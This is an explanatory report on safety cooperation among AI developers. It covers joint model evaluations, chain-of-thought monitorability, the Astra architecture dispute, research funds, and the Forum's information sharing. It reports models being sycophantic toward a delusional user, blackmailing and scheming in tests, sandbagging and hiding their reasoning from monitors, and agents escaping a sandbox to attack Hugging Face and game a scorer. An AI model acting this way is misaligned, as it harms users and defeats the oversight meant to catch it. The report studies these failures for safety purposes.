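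A model that refuses more often can still be less accurate when it answers. On questions about music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent of the time and Opus 4 refused 62 per cent. When they answered, Sonnet 4 was right a quarter of the time and Opus 4 half the time. Out of 100 such questions, Sonnet 4 would get about 5 right and 14 wrong, and Opus 4 would get about 19 right and 19 wrong.

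OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba thought OpenAI's models should refuse more questions and Anthropic's should answer more, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. The difference matters less when a model can look things up. With web browsing, current models did so well on the short questions that OpenAI called the test almost trivial.

### Sycophancy

Bowman and colleagues saw some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in all six models, though they were least concerned about o3. In the worst cases, a model encouraged a simulated user who appeared to have delusions. This was most common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually began by expressing doubt and suggesting that the user seek help, but became more encouraging after a few turns if the user ignored them.

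Even o3 did this in one conversation. The simulated user was a cancer patient who suspected an oncologist of poisoning them, and the story grew to include several murders and organised crime. o3 had a system prompt telling it to emphasise empathy, and it kept giving detailed advice on collecting evidence without ever questioning the story.

A test with a single question and answer would have missed this gradual change. In a research paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic said more generally that isolated prompts and refusal counts can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour in actual use, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

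Anthropic published sycophancy scores but no easily interpretable rates. The scores depend heavily on which scenarios the agent started from, so Bowman and colleagues treated only clear differences between models as meaningful.

### Blackmail, sabotage and deception

Anthropic also used hand-built fictional scenarios in which a model could decide on its own to do something harmful, such as blackmailing someone or leaking confidential documents. In these, o3 blackmailed someone in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The researchers had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with the other models'. GPT-4.1 behaved harmfully about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models, and GPT-4o did so about as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, or slightly less often.

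Models with low blackmail rates sometimes misbehaved in other ways instead. Bowman and colleagues therefore treated the results as proof that all the models would misbehave under some conditions, not as a measure of how misaligned each one was.

All the models also occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed journalists when executives tried to restore preferential treatment for luxury areas. The testing agent had made this easier by telling the model to act autonomously and mentioning a file of press contacts.

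Another test, SHADE-Arena, measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without a second AI model noticing. Claude models succeeded significantly more often than OpenAI's. Much of the gap came from general skill at using tools, where Anthropic's software put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. After accounting for this, o3 was worse at sabotage than expected and o4-mini was better. No model succeeded often enough to alarm the researchers.

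OpenAI tested for scheming, which here covers behaviour such as lying, deliberately doing badly on a test and claiming to have finished an impossible task. It had designed 13 scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it, and o4-mini schemed about as much. OpenAI found almost no difference overall between the two companies' models.

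Models with the same average scheming rate can behave very differently. A model that schemes in every run of one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 7.7 per cent, as does one that schemes in 7.7 per cent of runs in every scenario. The first has one serious, predictable fault, while the second could fail in any scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted how many scenarios had scheming rates of zero, below 5 per cent and below 50 per cent.

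The models' chains of thought also differed. When o3 planned to lie, it typically said so explicitly, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving someone. A developer that relies on reading the chain of thought would have more trouble catching a model like Opus 4, even if both models schemed equally often.

### Why the results don't give a ranking

Both companies warned against exact comparisons. The most basic reason was that each knew its own models better. Anthropic ran most of its conversations with software it had built for Claude, which handled tools through plain text instead of OpenAI's dedicated functions. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of all conversations, which Bowman and colleagues blamed almost entirely on their own set-up. They did not think this substantially changed the results on misuse or sycophancy,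 but it made the more complicated deception tests harder to interpret.

The two developers also tested Claude with different settings. OpenAI usually let the Claude models reason before answering, whereas Anthropic turned reasoning off in its automated conversations. The reports therefore describe somewhat different versions of Claude's behaviour, and combining their scores in one table would be a mistake.

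Many of the tests began as searches for a company's own weaknesses. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, people had found the prompts by attacking specific models and then reused them on others. Claude's good results were partly to be expected, since nobody had looked for the prompts that worked best against it. OpenAI had also developed almost all of its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems. This kind of test tends to favour the other company's models, which can do well because they are safer or because the test was built around another model's faults.

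The scenarios were also deliberately artificial. The researchers wanted to know what a model might try to do, and did not estimate how often such situations arise in practice or whether the attempt would succeed. Some models concluded that they were being tested, which may have changed their behaviour. Other kinds of evaluation have these problems too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings.

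Access was limited too. Neither company tested unreleased models. Through an API, testers can see what a model does but not how its developer trained it, so they often have to guess at the cause of a fault. Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on reading a model's private reasoning. It also could not include o3-pro, OpenAI's top reasoning model, because its software did not support the necessary interface.

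### What the companies learned and changed

Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already concluded. OpenAI's researchers had found that reasoning models tended to be more robust, and Anthropic's results for o3 were consistent with that. OpenAI was also already working on the misuse problems that Anthropic found. It considered the tests on whistleblowing, and on the odd spiritual language that models sometimes produce in very long conversations, useful because they covered situations outside its usual tests.

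In response to the weaknesses Anthropic found, OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, which it said had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the testing ended, so Anthropic's tests are unlikely to have contributed much to those improvements. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, and had changed its system prompts to reduce sycophancy further. It did not attribute these improvements to OpenAI's tests.

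The effect on the tests is easier to establish. Bowman and colleagues wrote that working with OpenAI's models had shown them many ways to improve their evaluations. Anthropic had meanwhile been releasing its test materials, including SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios, for other developers and independent researchers to use.

OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought common software would make another round easier, while Anthropic stressed the logistical work and expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its safety testing. Bowman and colleagues thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers and take fewer resources. However, developers can train their models to pass public tests, and it is harder to prepare for a competitor's private ones.

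### Comparison with the 2017 work

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind invented a training method together and published it in one paper. The two teams that worked in 2025 examined finished products and wrote separate reports. The 2025 work required much less trust because, apart from the relaxed filters, the companies gave each other little more than the access they already sold to customers. This may explain why cross-evaluation was possible when neither company would have wanted to share its training methods.

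The results were also useful for less time than the 2017 method, which was still the basis of important work on language models five years later. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the reports came out, and findings about GPT-4o lose most of their practical value once people stop using it. Testing can reveal that a model encourages delusions, but someone still has to find a way to prevent that.

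Both projects had evaluation errors. In 2017, human evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. In 2025, OpenAI's automatic grader marked safe answers as harmful. Researchers noticed both errors by looking at the behaviour itself instead of relying on the score. Checking this way becomes harder as the number of tests grows into the thousands.

### Talks about a second round

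OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2025 that they planned to expand their joint testing and hoped Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar. Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, wanted the testing to become a "regular practice", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. By then Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service. As of December 2026, neither these two companies nor any other pair of frontier developers appears to have published another round of joint tests.

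In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported talks between the two companies about a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. The companies and their lawyers had discussed it earlier that year, according to a summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. A contract might have made testing more regular, but on these terms it would not have given the companies more time to fix a fault before release.

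Reports disagree about whether the talks had ended. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described them as still under way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, which is weak evidence, but the word "neared" in The Information's headline also suggests the talks had ended.

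Elon Musk proposed something similar, and Mustafa Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, called it "the smartest safety idea in months". Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had warned about it. This would give the warning some force, but Ehsan points out that it also gives companies a reason not to take part. Testing creates a written record of known risks, which a developer can avoid by staying out. A law requiring every developer to take part would remove that option.

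OpenAI has since given outsiders much deeper access than the proposed agreement would have given Anthropic. In November 2026 it announced contracts with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, depending on the assessment, and Apollo can examine some models before public release. None of the four competes with OpenAI to build frontier models.

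## What else have researchers from rival developers produced together?

Researchers at competing developers have also signed joint position papers, usually in their own names rather than their employers'. The companies have paid into shared research funds and released test software that their rivals can use.

### A joint warning about readable reasoning

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It argues that developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but that they could easily lose this ability.

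Google DeepMind had 11 authors on the paper, OpenAI six and Anthropic five. Meta, Amazon, Scale AI and Magic had one each. The two lead authors were Tomek Korbak of the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, was also an author, as was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the 2018 paper at OpenAI and was now at the Institute. Four other experts endorsed the paper, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had left OpenAI and were working at two of its newer competitors.

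According to a footnote, the paper represents the views of the individual authors and not necessarily those of their institutions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of the authors, but OpenAI itself had made no commitments.

The main argument depends on the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Information passes through a Transformer's fixed number of layers in one direction, so a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down as text and then reads it. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and a problem takes 1,000 steps that each need one layer and the result of the step before. A single pass covers at most 100 steps, so the model has to write something down at least nine times. People can normally read these notes because the model learned to write from human text.

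Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to an outside computer, would require long planning of this kind. An automated monitor could then read the planning and block the action or pass it to a person for review. Models also tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. In earlier experiments, models that exploited a flaw in their reward often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

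A model might still do the incriminating part of its reasoning internally, and some harmful actions take little thought, so Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety methods.

Developers could also lose this source of information by accident, most obviously by rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks. If a grader penalises every mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Training answers to sound agreeable may also change the reasoning, since much the same network writes both. Long training that rewards only correct results does little to keep a model's reasoning in ordinary English. A new architecture could also allow long reasoning inside the network, with nothing written down.

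The authors asked developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.
3. Take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model.

These requests would only require a developer that chose an architecture with unreadable reasoning to consider the loss of readability and record its decision. Korbak and colleagues also accepted that a small loss of readability might be justified if a method greatly improved alignment. They made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users, because companies might then train models to keep embarrassing content out of it.

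The paper combines findings from several companies and universities into a common position and contains no new experiments. This is a different kind of cooperation from inventing and testing a method together.

### How developers responded

The Frontier Model Forum came closest to endorsing the advice on the companies' behalf. Its January 2026 issue brief, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommends that developers avoid training models' reasoning to "look nice". It also recommends architectures that need written reasoning, until researchers can learn as much by examining a model's internal workings. Both recommendations begin with "all else equal", and the Forum added that other considerations may override them.

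Work on the first request, for standard tests, began within months. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two inexpensive measures, legibility and coverage, which any capable language model can score. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes the steps that lead to the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a larger set of 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In April 2026 OpenAI promised to report such results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results to the cards of several older models (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026).

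OpenAI and Anthropic both had trouble keeping models' reasoning hidden from automated graders during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic overlooked it for a long time.

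OpenAI discovered that graders had read the reasoning of some recent models during part of their training. It saw no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Both companies deserve credit for disclosing their own mistakes, but the incidents suggest that good intentions are not enough to maintain this kind of norm.

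*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is to what the model does, how often a monitor detects misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor detect it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them disclosed all four. Each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer, so technical difficulty alone probably does not explain the gaps.

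### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a new architecture for part of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains the technique, known as recurrent depth or looped Transformers. The model passes information through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. In the example above, a model that could run through all 100 layers ten times would solve the 1,000-step problem without writing any notes.

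Looped models have considerable commercial appeal. In some studies, they matched ordinary models with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Their hidden reasoning also makes it harder for a competitor to train a cheaper model on their output.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring. He expected monitoring to become more difficult, but for reasons that did not depend on such changes in architecture. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was more worried that competitors would go further, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

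Pachocki and Kokotajlo had both signed the 2025 paper. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that people on both sides of the argument had written the original warning together. Adler's "redline" is stronger than anything in the 2025 paper or the Forum's brief. Both documents treat a loss of readable reasoning as a serious drawback that a developer should weigh against other considerations, and OpenAI could claim to have done this.

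OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and reported that it was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was better at controlling its own reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

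Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether a model could alter its reasoning on request. With chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published a post on the same ability titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

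OpenAI pointed out that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to hide. In OpenAI's broader evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that Astra can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

By publishing all this, OpenAI did what the 2025 paper had recommended. It is harder to tell from outside whether the company also followed the third recommendation, to use such results in release decisions. OpenAI went ahead with the release and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' versions of Astra used tools.

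*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI study, supports part of Pachocki's argument. The study used two indirect measures, a model's ability to reason without writing and its control over what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent. Some architectural changes also improved unwritten reasoning, which lends some support to the critics' concern about design.

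By the time of the dispute, Korbak and Balesni had moved to OpenAI, as had Jasmine Wang, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper. OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that they had been raising concerns about the readability of OpenAI models' reasoning. Korbak said his managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Balesni said they accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and Wang said they cited her access to an executive's email. OpenAI replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out about safety.

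Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, writing joint papers requires talking to people at other organisations, and some researchers may now be more careful about that.

Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. This work may show how much monitoring can still achieve. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has a team of six for four months and may publish unfavourable findings.

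Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that extra training can restore some of the monitorability a model has lost. Their method rewards reasoning that gives information about the model's eventual output. No monitor is used in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three degraded models they tested, but they had chosen these models to study the problem, and the method may not work as well on a system like Astra.

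### A joint paper on automated AI research

In late September 2026, Pachocki signed another paper with people from rival companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what might happen if AI systems took over the research that improves AI. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The 22 authors include Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, but nobody from Google DeepMind. Most of the others work at universities and nonprofits. Pistillo and colleagues list the paper as a publication of two research groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy, so again the companies themselves took no position.

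Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems do more research and the research produces better systems. AI systems already seem to be doing more of the research. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The loop will speed up only if the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

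Let A be the quality of AI software. If AI systems do all the research, and the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A, then:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ is how much additional labour speeds up research, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Earlier research on three subfields of AI gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the three are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take about 15 per cent longer than the last.

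The 17-month figure illustrates the formula and is not a forecast, because the estimates are very uncertain and the calculation leaves out limits on computing power and data. In two of the three subfields, the 90 per cent interval for r includes values below 1. Computing power also grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so the estimates may overstate the contribution of software research. If experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion.

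Chan and colleagues ask governments to require standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, to develop ways of slowing that automation, and to prepare for its consequences. They also suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation of AI systems before companies use them internally. Pachocki and Clark therefore supported rules that would bind their own employers. Chan and colleagues note that much of the data needed to judge the danger exists only inside the companies. The company data in the paper comes from what each developer had already published. Pooling unpublished data would have made the research stronger, but would have required the companies' consent.

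### Money for outside researchers

The companies themselves back two research funds. They do no research together through these funds, and universities and nonprofits do most of the work.

The table compares the AI Safety Fund with the Alignment Project, a British government programme. The descriptions come from the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* and the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, respectively.

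| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Start | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| Size | More than $10 million | £27 million by February 2026 |
| Company backers | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other backers | Four philanthropic donors | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and philanthropic donors |
| Manager | Frontier Model Forum | UK AI Security Institute |

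The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the AI Safety Fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has managed the fund directly since then. This could make grantees who study the risks of the developers' products reluctant to criticise those companies. The Forum chose its most recent group of projects, announced in December 2025, from over 100 proposals (Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).

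The fund has produced some usable results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* describes SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which helps show whether a model could assist someone with dangerous work on viruses. The fund also supported benchmarks for bacterial threats. Tests for catastrophic misuse are the work that rival developers have most reason to fund together.

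The Alignment Project is larger and further removed from the companies. It received over 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method that should have more predictable results.

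OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said the money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The first awards date only from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research.

These are small sums for the companies. Based on revenue estimates for late 2026, Anthropic takes in the equivalent of the whole AI Safety Fund in little more than an hour, and OpenAI takes in what it contributed to the Alignment Project in slightly less than an hour.

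### Test software for common use

A developer can also publish its tests for competitors to use, as OpenAI did with Gym and Anthropic did with several tests from the 2025 cross-evaluation. In April 2026 OpenAI published most of the datasets in its monitorability suite, along with code for calculating the scores. Guan and colleagues hoped that other frontier developers would begin to report results for their own models, though none of them has to use the tools.

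Shared code matters here because small choices can change the result. In one type of test, researchers run a model 30 times on a problem and 30 times on the same problem with an addition, such as a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the addition changes the model's behaviour, a monitor should be able to detect this in the reasoning. At first, OpenAI counted every problem on which the behaviour became more common. But when an addition has no effect, chance alone produces an apparent increase about half the time, and the monitor then loses points for failing to detect an effect that doesn't exist.

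This error had made monitorability seem to fall late in one training run. Guan and colleagues corrected it by using 18 of each 30 runs to decide whether the addition has a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score, so that a lucky result in the first group does not distort the score. With this method, too few valid problems remained in the later stages of that training run for the apparent fall to be worth reporting. Two companies that handled such cases differently could publish conflicting scores for equally readable models.

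OpenAI left out tests that use private or restricted data, so competitors can reproduce only part of the suite. OpenAI also does not maintain the sample program that shows how to run the released tests. It is unclear whether any competitor has published results from the suite.

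## How do developers tell each other about risks and incidents?

The Frontier Model Forum runs a standing private channel that frontier developers can use to warn each other. The best-documented case of developers learning from another's failure is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The public evidence suggests that other developers learned about the break-in from published announcements.

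### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and these six were still the only members in June 2026, which left out SpaceX's AI division. The Forum admits companies with a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be almost a year behind the leaders and still qualify.

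According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members fund the organisation through fees, and their representatives sit on its operating board. The people who oversee the Forum therefore work for the companies whose products create the risks. Its executive director is Chris Meserole. The Forum does not give its staff size or fees there. It is a nonprofit under the part of the American tax code for business associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

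The Frontier Model Forum's three tasks are to identify good safety practices and support standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. It works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and it also manages the AI Safety Fund. It publishes technical reports and shorter issue briefs, including briefs in early 2025 on risk thresholds in companies' safety frameworks and on how to report the results of biological safety tests. Anyone can read these publications, but more sensitive information is shared under a private agreement.

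### The information-sharing agreement

All the members signed this agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or ways to corrupt a model's training data
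- threats, such as details of who is trying to break into a developer's models or manipulate them, and by what route
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own

The third kind is the most commercially sensitive because it can reveal how advanced an unreleased model is. The agreement is voluntary, so members can withhold information without breaking it.

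Only members receive the information. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it still described this as future work.

Developers that share information about risks are protected mainly by limits on how recipients may use it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. A member may use a rival's warning to improve its defences, design new tests or train a model to close a known safety gap, but not simply to build a better product. The Forum has also set up legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

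These limits are easier to apply to information about jailbreaks than about capabilities. A company can restrict a file of dangerous prompts to its security team, but its researchers can't forget that a competitor's model has done something theirs has not. In its public descriptions, the Forum does not explain how it would detect or penalize misuse of the information.

Legal uncertainty may also discourage sharing. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (June 2026) asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can tell each other under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the government might have to make public what companies had told it voluntarily.

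### What members have shared

Before the members signed, the Forum tried out briefings on their publications. It told researchers at other members about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious use of its models.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security vulnerabilities. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, meaning questions about biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

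So far, the only evidence that the agreement works comes from the Forum, which runs it. The Forum did not name any company that had received a warning, or any fault that a company had fixed as a result. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published collection of jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish totals without much danger, such as the number of warnings and how quickly recipients acted on them.

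The most specific outside report concerns attempts to copy models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but American developers accuse Chinese competitors of distilling American models without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies were using the Forum in the spring of 2026 to help each other detect such attempts. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

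Meserole gave Congress a safety reason for this work. Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, and if the copying company releases the new model openly, anyone can use it. The concern is reasonable, but the members would want to stop the copying even if the copies were safe. An anonymous source told reporters that US officials estimate distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in lost profit. Distillation is therefore an easy test of the agreement, because all the members are potential victims and the suspected culprits are outside the group. Cooperation against it is little evidence that a member would warn the others about its own failures.

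### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of very difficult cybersecurity problems. The models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to do this, and nobody there knew about it for a week.

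The table combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (late August 2026) with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the companies knew and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but did not recognise the wider problem |
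| 11–13 July | The agents carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected an attack by AI agents that week, without knowing whose model they used |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI began to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its responsibility |

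OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates this to 17 July, and Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, to 16 July. According to Willison's timeline, which he based on a talk that OpenAI staff gave in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July to ask it to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

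An agreement to share warnings would not have prevented this delay, because OpenAI had not noticed the attack and Hugging Face had not identified the developer. Hugging Face was also not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, so it had no right to warnings under the members' agreement.

Once OpenAI knew, it also notified the maker of the software through which the agents had escaped, and the owners of other online services where the agents had used people's accounts. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

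The victim, Hugging Face, also told the providers of commercial frontier models about a problem with their safety filters. When it tried to analyse the attack with those models, the filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers. After the complaint, OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders greater access to its models.

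### What the investigators published

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR called this access an excellent precedent.

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating. This corrected OpenAI's July statement that the agents were looking for the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI added that its own version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to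 defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

This matters to other developers because the two explanations suggest different remedies. Hiding the solutions better would not stop an agent that already has them. The more general problem was reward hacking, which OpenAI and DeepMind had observed in much simpler systems in 2017.

OpenAI's report contained other lessons that a competitor could use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible. It had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and it estimated that its latest monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

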